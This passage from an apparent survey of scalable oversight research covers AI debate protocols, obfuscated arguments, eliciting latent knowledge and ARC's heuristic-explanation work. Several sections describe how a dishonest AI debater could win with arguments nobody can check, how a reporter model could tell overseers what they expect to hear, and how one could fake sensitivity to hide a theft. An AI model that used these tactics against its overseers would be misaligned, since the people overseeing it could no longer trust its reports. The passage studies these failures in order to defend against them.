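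### How often would this happen?

Richard Ngo published a defence of debate in January 2021, a few weeks after Barnes and Christiano's post. Their findings did not discourage him too much, partly because the questions were physics puzzles, which are meant to be counterintuitive and sometimes confuse people with doctorates in physics. People who can solve such a puzzle in one way often can't assess other ways of solving it. So he thought that confusing debates about these puzzles reveal little about debates on subjects that both debaters know thoroughly. He also pointed out that nobody had yet seen how leading physicists would judge the debates, and suggested that experts might be able to refute the misleading arguments after a few weeks of practice.

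This is a fair criticism of the evidence, since the team had not tested the arguments on other experts. It is a less convincing reason to expect the problem to disappear. Practice would help dishonest debaters as well, and an AI system may also know an answer by one route but be unable to assess other routes, in which case a dishonest debater would use one the system can't assess.

Ngo's second suggestion was to let debaters make predictions that people can test. He argued that people debated for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics until they began to rely on experiments. In the debate about the pipes, anyone could have built the apparatus and measured the jets, and the result would have settled the question even if nobody found the error in the other argument. Ngo expected predictions to be especially useful for safety, because people worry about harmful actions, which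 have verifiable consequences.

Predictions would help most with the parts of an argument that can be tested separately and in advance. In the vault example, the owner can test whether a dust cover slides or a camera works, but can only find out whether a plan keeps the diamond safe by carrying it out, and may not notice a theft even then.

He also thought the OpenAI team expected too much. They wanted a method that would reveal everything a model knows, but even helpful people can't put all their knowledge into words. A method that reliably revealed some of a model's knowledge would already be useful, and to prevent disasters it would only have to be good enough to detect them. This standard is reasonable, but it makes it important to know which knowledge a method can't reveal, because a method that works well on many questions could still fail to show whether a particular plan is safe.

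Barnes gave reasons for optimism in a 2025 comment on a newer protocol intended to deal with the problem. One was that obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for an arbitrary claim. She found it plausible that the method she and Christiano had sketched would fail under fairly weak assumptions about how debaters' knowledge is structured. If so, dishonest debaters could use the tactic only on certain questions.

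She also thought that most of what debaters know might have a compact and stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its steps change a little. The honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence, as in the example with 32 lines. She thought exceptions were easy to find, such as Christiano's example of a system that learns to translate a language without any translated examples, but that they might be relatively rare. She offered no new data to support these hopes. To test them, she favoured experiments that use well-trained judges and require very reliable answers over experiments that look for a small average improvement.

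She also hoped for a protocol that could identify when debaters would be able to find any error that existed. The judge could then trust Bob's proof of a primality test when Alice finds no error in it, but give no weight to Bob's failure to factor a huge number. Such a protocol would let people accept some honest arguments that are both long and fragile, which Ray's rule would discard. It would not help with knowledge for which no human-understandable argument exists.

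## Protocols for debaters with limited computation

The simplest defence against an obfuscated argument is to make Alice write out her whole case in steps that a person could judge. Bob can then go through them and find the faulty one. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras show how much this achieves. They call a debate doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less.

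### Writing out every step

Suppose a person could settle a question by following written instructions for T steps, some of which call for human judgement. The debate has three moves.

1. Alice writes out all T steps. Where the instructions call for a judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step and says that it is wrong.
3. The judge looks at that step and the earlier results it depends on, and asks a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

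For the legal contract, each step is a prediction that a careful person would approve one passage. If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong. Bob can find a wrong step by following the instructions himself and comparing his results with hers.

| | Computation | Questions put to people |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater | About T log T steps | None |
| Dishonest debater | Unlimited | None |
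| Judge | About *l* log T steps, where *l* is the length of a question | At most one |

The factor log T appears because specifying a position in a transcript of T steps takes about log₂ T bits, or about 20 bits for a million steps. Unlimited computation doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because a wrong step is wrong however she chose it. An obfuscated argument fails too, because Bob can check every step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the result as extending reliable oversight to computations that the judge could not feasibly perform. The PCP theorem doesn't reduce the judge's work in this way when the steps depend on a black box.

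Alice can also propose the plan herself and add an argument for it. The plan and the argument then serve as a witness, so the debate can settle problems in NP, or in MA if people's answers vary at random. Barnes and Christiano had argued that debaters with limited computation could not help a judge solve problems beyond MA. Doubly-efficient debate stays within that limit, but the judge does not have to read the argument.

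### When people disagree

People often disagree about a judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, which must leave out any study with clear flaws in its methods. For each such judgement, Alice states a probability, such as a three-quarters chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

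If Bob does not object, the debate needs a random outcome that neither side can rig. Each debater picks a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's choice. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. The result is random as long as at least one of them picks at random. The study counts as flawed if the result is at most 0.75.

This version works well only if small changes in people's answers have a limited effect on the conclusion. If every probability shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most *K*ε, for some fixed number *K*. The honest debater then needs about *K*²T log T steps, and the judge needs about *K*² answers from people. If a conclusion depends on all T judgements going the same way, *K* can be as large as T, and the judge saves no work.

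The number of answers required about the disputed step does not grow with the length of the review, but it can still be large. With the constants in the published proof, it is about 20 million even when *K* is 1. A more careful proof could probably lower it a great deal.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict people's answers very accurately and that those answers are right. The paper lists both assumptions as open problems. The second assumption matters most for long arguments, where a dishonest Alice can search more steps for a question that people get wrong.

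### When the human version is too long to write

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the extended Church–Turing thesis to answer the objection that some computations might not break down into steps that people can judge. The thesis holds that a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slow-down. Human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, so the human way of doing a task should take at most polynomially more steps than the AI system's way.

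Nobody has proved the thesis, and large quantum computers would probably be an exception, but today's AI systems run on ordinary chips. A more serious weakness is that the thesis does not guarantee the steps are relevant to whether the answer is true. With enough time, a person could check every multiplication inside a neural network and confirm that it outputs "the diamond is safe" without learning whether the diamond is safe.

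The post accepts a milder form of the objection, that the human version may be polynomially longer than the machine's and still be far too long. Suppose the system reasons in 1,000 steps. If the human version takes the square of that, a machine can easily write out the million steps. If it takes the tenth power, writing out the 10³⁰ steps at a billion a second would take about 30 trillion years. The post's example is a language model that has learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, while the human justification is about as long as the data. This knowledge is non-obfuscated by the NP standard, because the human version has polynomial length, but in practice nobody could check it by having Alice write everything out.

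Alice could instead write out only the machine's version and expand the one step that Bob disputes. Suppose the machine's version has 1,000 steps, each of which takes 1,000 human steps to justify. The full human version has a million steps, but Alice writes only 2,000. With five such levels, she writes 5,000 steps instead of 10¹⁵.

Unfortunately, this brings back obfuscated arguments, because some of the machine-level steps may be questions that neither debater can answer.

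The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions by giving her related ones built around answers he already knows. If Alice claims to know that a huge number has no factors in some range, Bob can multiply two primes of his own choosing and ask a fresh copy of her about the product. This works only if Alice can't tell Bob's problem from a real one, and for some kinds of problem nobody knows how to create an example along with its solution. The copy might also say that it doesn't know, which proves little unless the two problems are equally hard.

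### One debater divides and the other estimates

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show where he is wrong. Bob no longer has to find the error in Alice's argument. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the paper's main theorem.

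In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare Bob's position to reviewing a program written as one giant function. The reviewer can be fairly sure it has bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer may not know where they are either.

The debate divides the claim *d* times, into *q* subclaims each time. A rule that everyone knows, such as "all of them must be true" or "most of them must be true", combines the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim. The developers also choose a number ρ (rho), which sets how quickly the stakes rise.

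At the start, Alice says whether the claim is true and Bob gives a probability that it is. The system then draws a random verdict, which is "true" with Bob's probability, and Alice earns 1/ρ^(*d*+1) if the verdict matches her answer. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She divides the claim into *q* subclaims.
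3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The system draws one combination according to these probabilities and applies the rule to it. The result is 1 for true and 0 for false.
5. If Alice said "too low", she scores the result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she scores the reverse, and "about right" scores nothing.
6. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it becomes the one in dispute.

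In the last round, a person judges the claim, and that verdict replaces the random draw. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence, so the copy can't tailor it to the dispute. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the opening reward is 1/256, and the rounds are worth up to 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and Alice says this is too low. If his probabilities for the subclaims then imply an 80% chance, he has contradicted himself, and Alice earns half the stake on average. He can avoid this by choosing subclaim probabilities that imply 30%. But if the claim is true, at least one of those probabilities must be wrong, and an honest Alice then disputes the one that is furthest off.

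### One hidden error among ten subclaims

Suppose Alice makes a false claim and divides it into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. In ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess, and he would be right one time in ten.

Here Bob says that the claim is false and that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the one. Every combination the system draws then contains one false subclaim, which agrees with his earlier answer, so Alice earns nothing from the comparison. She has to pick a subclaim, and Bob has given each a 90% chance of being true. If a person now judges it and Alice has said "too low", she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth. Her average is

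0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice also gains nothing on average by saying "too high". If she divides the subclaim into ten more subclaims with the same trick, Bob's probability for the next one is usually off by only one part in a hundred. Alice can gain on average only if she knows something about where the error is that Bob's probabilities leave out.

The soundness half of the theorem extends this to every strategy that Alice might use. For each one there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most

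(the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η (eta) is a margin that can be as small as the developers like, although Bob's computation grows with 1/η². The result holds even if Alice's arguments are badly constructed or contain subclaims that nobody can answer.

The proof builds Bob's probabilities in stages. He starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. As long as some simple test that draws on Alice's abilities can distinguish his probabilities from the true answers, the procedure adjusts the probabilities in the direction the test indicates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it stops after a limited number of adjustments. But nobody can run the procedure, because each adjustment uses the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, and training would still have to find him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating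 Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he has time to respond to her latest strategy.

A reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models, and that Alice could win with false arguments if she were much stronger than Bob. He thought letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or context should stop her from hiding things from him, provided the two are alike. Another reader worried that Alice could choose subclaims on which people have a consistent bias. Irving agreed that this is a big problem. Debate only speeds up an evaluation that people could in principle carry out in full, so it doesn't correct a bias that would spoil the full evaluation.

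### How much an argument can depend on small errors

An honest Alice also needs to be able to win. The completeness half of the theorem guarantees her at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average against any Bob, however powerful, if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the rule gives the wrong answer with probability at most ρε.

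Take a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, Bob has to cast doubt on at least a sixth of all the studies. He does this least conspicuously by choosing them at random from the supporting two thirds, which makes his probability for each supporting study wrong by

(1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

The conclusion is then wrong every time, so an error of 1/4 in the parts produces an error of 1 in the whole, and ρ is 4. If all *q* subclaims must be true, Bob can choose one at random. Each probability is wrong by only 1/*q*, but the conclusion is again wrong every time, so ρ is *q*. The same calculation gives the other values in this table, which are for a large number of studies unless a specific number is listed.

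| What the claim depends on | ρ |
|---|---|
| A majority of studies, when all agree | 2 |
| A majority, when 90% agree | 2.25 |
| A majority, when two thirds agree | 4 |
| A majority, when 55% agree | 11 |
| A majority, when 50 of 99 agree | 50 |
| All *q* subclaims being true | *q* |

Stability limits how fast Bob can shrink his lie. If he is wrong by 64 percentage points about a claim with a 4-stable argument, he must be wrong by at least 16 points about some subclaim to stay consistent, and by at least 4 points one level further down. The stakes rise sixteenfold over those two levels, so he loses just as much for the smaller error.

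Without stability, an honest Alice may earn almost nothing. Suppose the developers set ρ to 4, and Alice has a sound argument with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, which people can judge directly. Against an honest Bob, she earns 1/16, or about 0.06. But a dishonest Bob can say that the claim is false because exactly one step is wrong, and that he doesn't know which. Alice then loses the opening reward and finds no inconsistency. She picks a step and a person confirms it, but Bob had given that step a 99.9% probability of being correct, so she gains only 0.001. If she had been lying with an obfuscated argument, she would have earned about zero. The theorem would apply again if the developers set ρ to 1,000, but it would then guarantee her only a millionth.

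### What stability costs

The guaranteed gap between Alice's rewards for honesty and for lying determines how many debates the developers must run to detect it during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly ρ*ᵈ* debates. If Bob picked subclaims at random in an ordinary debate, he would need about *qᵈ* debates to find a single error, so their protocol helps when ρ is much smaller than *q*.

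A proof gives the opposite result. Suppose it has T = 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, and Alice halves it at each level. A stretch of proof is correct only if both halves are, so *q* and ρ are both 2, and it takes 20 levels to reach a single step. The guaranteed reward is

1/ρ^(*d*+1) = 1/2²¹ = 1/(2T),

or about one in two million. A Bob who tosses a coin at each level reaches a single faulty step with probability 1/2²⁰, or 1/T. So the protocol gains nothing over random search. Dividing the proof differently does not help, because ρ equals *q* whenever every part must be right, and *qᵈ* is always the number of steps.

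The bound on Bob's own computation is also high. It grows with 1/η², and the margin η has to be smaller than the reward gap. For the halved proof, this makes the bound at least 4T², or more than four trillion, before counting the other factors. Checking the entire proof would take only about T log T, or 20 million. Another factor is 2^(3*q*), because Bob gives a probability for every combination of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about 10⁸⁹ for 99 studies. These are upper bounds, and a trained model might need much less computation, but the theorem supports the method only when each claim has few subclaims.

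### A simpler protocol and a lower bound

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with a simpler game. Alice divides the claim into subclaims and gives her answer to each. Bob works out whether her argument is ρ-stable at those answers, and she loses at once if it isn't. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

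If Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim and fewer than half really do, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it do not. Bob randomly picks a paper she counted as supporting the claim, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false answer, even if he doesn't know which papers she has misrepresented. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false answer could have changed the result, so he rejects the argument as too sensitive.

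Over *d* levels, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims at each of three levels and ρ = 4, that probability is at least 1 in 64. Running 191 debates therefore gives at least a 95% chance of catching Alice, even though the full tree has 970,299 final subclaims. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier protocol's guarantee holds only on average over questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

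Their protocol handles the same stable arguments as before, and they prove that it cannot be improved much without further assumptions. Suppose each division has a sensitivity of at least ρ and each final subclaim is a separate question for the human-judgement oracle. To be right with probability 1 − ε, Bob and the judge must together ask the oracle at least (1 − 2ε)ρ*ᵈ* questions. For the halved proof with a million steps and 95% reliability, this is about 944,000 questions. The bound also applies to doubly-efficient debate, because although the judge asks only one question, Bob has to go through the whole argument to know which subclaim to point to.

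The bound assumes that Bob can learn about a step only by asking. A debater who could recognise a false subclaim before checking its steps could follow a single path to the error, as Bob did in the debate about counting primes. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption. They find it implausible that anyone could describe human judgement precisely enough to use the methods behind IP = PSPACE, but leave open whether a weaker kind of access would be enough.

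### True arguments that the rules reject

Under either protocol, Alice may know the truth and have a correct argument but still lose because the argument is too sensitive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, since a lying Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument. Ray's rule of disbelieving arguments that seem obfuscated also gave up some usefulness for safety, but it required the judge to recognise such arguments. The scoring here has the same effect without anyone having to tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one.

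Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post with Christiano, because it rules out proofs and other arguments in which errors can accumulate, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading. The revised version allows such arguments in principle, but checking them is then no easier than random search. The honest arguments about physics would probably have had the same difficulty.

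One remedy is to collect more evidence for each subclaim. Brown-Cohen and Irving use a majority-vote method that goes back to John von Neumann to show that an argument has a stable version if there are enough independent pieces of evidence for the claims that people judge directly. If three cameras in the vault each have a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three depend on the same cable, the majority may still be wrong 10% of the time. The protocol does not check for independence, so somebody has to establish it separately. When an argument relies on such votes, a mistake about independence can lead people to accept something false, so stability affects the protocol's correctness as well as its usefulness.

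Algebraic methods can produce independent evidence for almost any problem by extending it to many new questions, much as Shamir's method does with polynomials. Irving pointed out that this would not help, because Alice also has to know the answers to the new questions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to write mathematical subclaims as Lean proofs and using prover-estimator debate for the rest. They hope that the problems people care about either depend on every part being exactly right, as proofs do, or rest on many pieces of noisy evidence, as most scientific findings do. This division is sensible for a claim such as "the drug works", where the statistics need exact calculation and the choice of studies needs judgement.

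But some arguments belong to neither group. A contract in which every passage matters depends on human judgement, so Lean cannot check it, and it is too sensitive for prover-estimator debate. Doubly-efficient debate can handle it, because Alice can write out a prediction for each passage. The case for the diamond's safety may be harder. It is just as sensitive and depends just as much on judgement, but it may be too long for Alice to write.

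## Knowledge learned from data without step-by-step reasons

Debaters need an argument to dispute, and Alice may know something without having one. Barnes and Christiano worked on the hypothesis that people and models know things in broadly two ways, either by reasoning step by step about what follows from what or by learning from data and generalising to new cases. Debate was designed for step-by-step reasoning. A doctor who has seen thousands of X-rays may be justifiably 90% confident that a shadow is harmless, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could verify, because that confidence doesn't rest on a chain of steps. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts may trust a concept because of experience and an intuitive sense of how to use it, not because it follows from simpler principles.

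### Checking a track record

Barnes said in her interview with Filan that when a model uses this kind of knowledge in a debate, it claims that a rule of thumb worked on all its training data and seemed reasonable beforehand. To check this, the judge would have to go through the training data, and do so again whenever a debate depended on another such rule.

A judge can estimate the doctor's success rate from a random sample of past cases. If the doctor was right in 90% of them, a sample of 300 will usually give the rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, however many cases there are. A few mistakes in the records would hardly change the result, so the claim is stable. But a single answer from a large model may combine thousands of rules, many of them relevant to only a few past cases, and the model may be unable to list them. A good record is also weak evidence about the vault, because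 its owner may never learn what happened to the diamond.

In the forum thread about the vault, the commenter who used NP or PSPACE as the standard gave a related reason for calling the predictor's knowledge obfuscated. Suppose the predictor is a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on those that point to it. The network may work "just because", meaning that it fits the data but nobody can say why it has that form. A convincing argument that the diamond is in the room would then have to show both that the network is a good explanation of reality and that it implies the diamond is there.

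Debate might help establish what the network implies, since that is a calculation that debaters can split into parts. It is harder to show that the network describes reality. Two networks can predict the same video equally well but imply different things about the diamond, because only one includes a screen in front of the camera. The video alone gives the owner no reason to prefer either network.

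### Training a model to report what it knows

Christiano and colleagues consider training a reporter, which shares the predictor's work of figuring out what is going on and answers questions about it, without asking the model for an argument. For the training data, a weak AI system operates the vault, so that people can follow everything from the video and the list of actions. The weak system may try to tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways. The developers hope that a reporter trained on these easy questions will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and the most natural way to answer may be to translate that understanding into human language.

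Training may instead produce the human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe. The table compares its answers with those of the honest direct translator.

| Situation | Label people give | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on its pedestal, in plain view | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A trick fools the people who write the labels | Safe | Stolen | Safe |
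| After training, a screen hides a theft | None | Stolen | Safe |

If people label 10,000 cases without a mistake, the direct translator and the human simulator both get a perfect score, so the data does not favour the honest translator. If a trick fools people in five of those cases, the translator disagrees with five labels and the simulator with none, so training favours the simulator. More data of the same kind would not help.

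Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case. They describe their research as a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a possible situation in which it would fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an example of a builder's proposal. When the video looks normal, the human simulator nearly always gives the same answer, whereas honest answers depend on events off camera. So the builder could reward reporters whose answers vary more or are more sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state.

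The breaker replies that a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person who sees a normal video would put the chance of a hidden theft at 1%. The reporter could announce a theft in a random 1% of such cases. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state, but they would not identify the nights when a theft took place. If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating honestly, this trick is also simpler and faster than translating honestly.

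Friedl and colleagues (2026) have since defined the problem formally, using diagrams that show how variables, decisions and rewards influence one another. This definition makes it possible to prove that a method works, but finding such a method is still the hard part.

Even with an honest reporter, the predictor's knowledge would still be obfuscated, because the owner couldn't establish an answer from a small part of its explanation. The owner would rely on a single argument that the training method produces honest reporters, rather than a separate argument for each answer. That would be a great improvement, but nobody has such an argument.

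### Letting people judge the assumptions

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* addresses the same obstacle, that people can train a model only on questions they can answer. It proposes that people judge the assumptions a model has learned instead of each conclusion.

1. A training procedure proposes a set of assumptions *z*, written in a form that people can use.
2. People judge how plausible *z* is, apart from how well it fits the data.
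3. People use *z* to predict answers that are already known.
4. The procedure looks for the *z* with the highest total of

   log (plausibility of *z*) + the sum of log (probability that people using *z* give to each known answer).

5. People use the winning *z* to answer new questions.

In practice, models trained to imitate people would have to do most of this work.

Suppose the data consist of 1,000 labelled photographs of moles, and clinicians usually place a ruler beside moles that worry them. One candidate for *z* is that irregular edges indicate cancer, and another is that rulers do. People give each correct label a probability of 95% if they assume the first and 96% if they assume the second. The ruler assumption therefore fits the whole set better by a factor of (0.96/0.95)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 35,000. The edge assumption is chosen only if people find it more than about 35,000 times as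 plausible as the ruler assumption.

A better candidate combines the two: irregular edges indicate cancer, and clinics tend to measure worrying moles. This predicts the labels at least as well as the ruler alone, and people find it easy to believe. They can also conclude from it that a ruler in a photograph taken at home should be ignored. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels might have learned to rely on the ruler without anyone noticing.

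A developer could instead ask a model to predict the labels and explain its reasoning, and penalise explanations that sound suspicious, but the explanation would not have to match whatever produced the prediction. In imitative generalisation, people make the predictions from *z*, so *z* has to contain the knowledge.

The method is still a research proposal with serious open questions. For a large model, *z* might be longer than anyone could read, and its parts might interact in ways that people miss when they judge them one at a time. People might only have to decide whether a small change makes *z* more or less plausible, and AI assistants or debate could help them. But relying on debate would bring back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

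People may also have to give up some accuracy. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a gap between the understanding that gradient descent can build and what an inquiry that humans can follow could build with similar computing power. (Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its errors.) If the gap is large, the best *z* that people can use will predict less well than a model whose reasons nobody knows, and developers will be tempted to use the model instead.

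### Explanations that only a machine has to understand

The Alignment Research Center now looks for explanations that no human needs to read. It starts from heuristic arguments, which make a conclusion likely without proving it. In 2023, Filan interviewed Mark Xu, one of the center's researchers, about "Formalizing the presumption of independence", a paper that tries to formalise this kind of reasoning. The title refers to the practice of treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

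The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. A program classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. If each holds once in a million cases, and the structure of the model suggests that they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this chance by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three chances separately takes about three million. Unlike a valid proof, the estimate may need revising as people learn more. It would have to rise, for example, if someone found that the conditions tend to occur together.

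Mathematicians reason like this too. Most believe that each digit appears equally often in π, though nobody has proved it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers attributes this belief to a principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation.

The explanation need not be a proof. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a convincing informal account of why, but the proof relies on unproved assumptions stronger than the Riemann Hypothesis.

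### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns Gowers's principle into a precise conjecture about circuits. The circuits map 3*n* bits to 3*n* bits and are reversible, so no two inputs give the same output. For a circuit C, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

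This property would be an astonishing coincidence in a circuit that behaved like a random shuffle. For *n* = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and each has about a one in a million chance of giving an output that does too. One would therefore expect about a million such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

which is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵'⁰⁰⁰ for *n* = 20. Some circuits have the property all the same. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones, and anyone who looks at the circuit can see why.

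The conjecture says that there is always something of this kind to see. It claims that some polynomial-time program V, which reads a circuit C and a string π (here a name for an explanation, not the number), behaves as follows:

- whenever P(C) is true, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false. This is because any circuit D that reads *n* bits and answers yes or no can be turned into a reversible circuit. The reversible circuit leaves its input unchanged if D answers yes to the first *n* bits, and otherwise flips the last *n* bits. An input ending in *n* zeros then gives an output ending in *n* zeros exactly when D answers yes. So the new circuit has the property exactly when D never answers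 yes, and a short proof of the property would also prove that D never answers yes.

The 99% gives V much more freedom, because V may accept circuits that lack the property as long as the circuits it accepts are rare. Suppose a circuit passes its first *n* bits through unchanged and scrambles the rest. The first *n* bits then make no difference to whether an output ends in *n* zeros. For *n* = 20, only about a million settings of the remaining bits end in 20 zeros, and each has about a one in a million chance of giving an unwanted output. On average, one setting gives an unwanted output, and the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. V should accept this structure as an explanation even though most circuits that have it lack the property, because an explanation in this sense doesn't have to do more than raise the probability from almost nothing to 37%.

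### Objections and results

One reader of *A computational no-coincidence principle* objected in the comments that some patterns surely hold for a long time without any short reason, citing Gödel's speed-up theorem. The reader also thought that most true statements about simple programs just happen to be true, such as the statement that a particular program stops after exactly 100 steps.

The replies agreed that many ordinary facts have no explanation, but the conjecture concerns coincidences too unlikely to occur even once among all the circuits people could choose from. For *n* = 20, there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ random circuits of the kind the Center suggests. If each had a 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ chance of having the property, we would expect none to have it. The circuits that do have it must therefore differ from random shuffles, though this does not mean a short string can always describe the difference.

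The Center also examined small reversible circuits chosen at random from those with the property, and reported that it was immediately evident why each one had it. Small circuits cannot contain much complicated structure, so this is weak evidence about large ones. According to the same comments, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the computational no-coincidence conjecture. The Center proved a similar principle for random graphs with far more triangles than expected, but for a reason it found uninteresting. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

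A proof may be impossible even if the conjecture is true. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it, because a proof would have to rule out the possibility that some circuit has the property by sheer luck. A refutation would have to show that some circuits have the property with no short explanation, and do so without identifying them, because a proof that a specific family of circuits all have the property would itself serve as a short explanation.

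Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. In this version, the coincidence is that no input in a given set produces an all-negative output. This is surprising only if different inputs give nearly independent outputs. They show that wide networks with random weights have this property exactly when the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The popular function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.4, so it meets the zero-average condition only if that amount is subtracted. Without this correction, the outputs for different inputs become increasingly similar in deeper layers.

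Dunbar and Aaronson say that if the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure in a network. If it is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits are common and that people should expect to find them in AI models.

Even if the conjecture is true, there is no guarantee that anyone can find the explanation. A factor of RSA-2048 is a short witness too, and Bob could not find one. Cryptographers also believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond its outputs. A model's weights could in principle be scrambled in the same way. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes a plan to avoid this by recording each new structure as it forms during training. According to the account, the Center doesn't yet fully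 understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it.

### Estimates without samples

Meanwhile, the Center has adopted a more concrete goal. It wants programs that estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random testing does in the same time. Its matching sampling principle is the claim that such programs always exist, given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

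The estimate must be mechanistic, a term the Center has not formally defined. Roughly, the program may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a heuristic argument suggests that a network averages 0, but 100 random inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic program would change its estimate only for those 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and answer 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0. It could answer 1 only if given an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. This caution is sensible for a model that may behave well only when people are likely to test it, although it looks unreasonable for an ordinary network.

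The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a first success, for multilayer perceptrons (a simple kind of layered network). The method tracks an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer without running the network on any input. On networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer, it beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Sampling is almost useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than one in the number of samples. With a similar amount of arithmetic, the new method sometimes estimated the probability of events 100 times rarer than that with an error below 30%.

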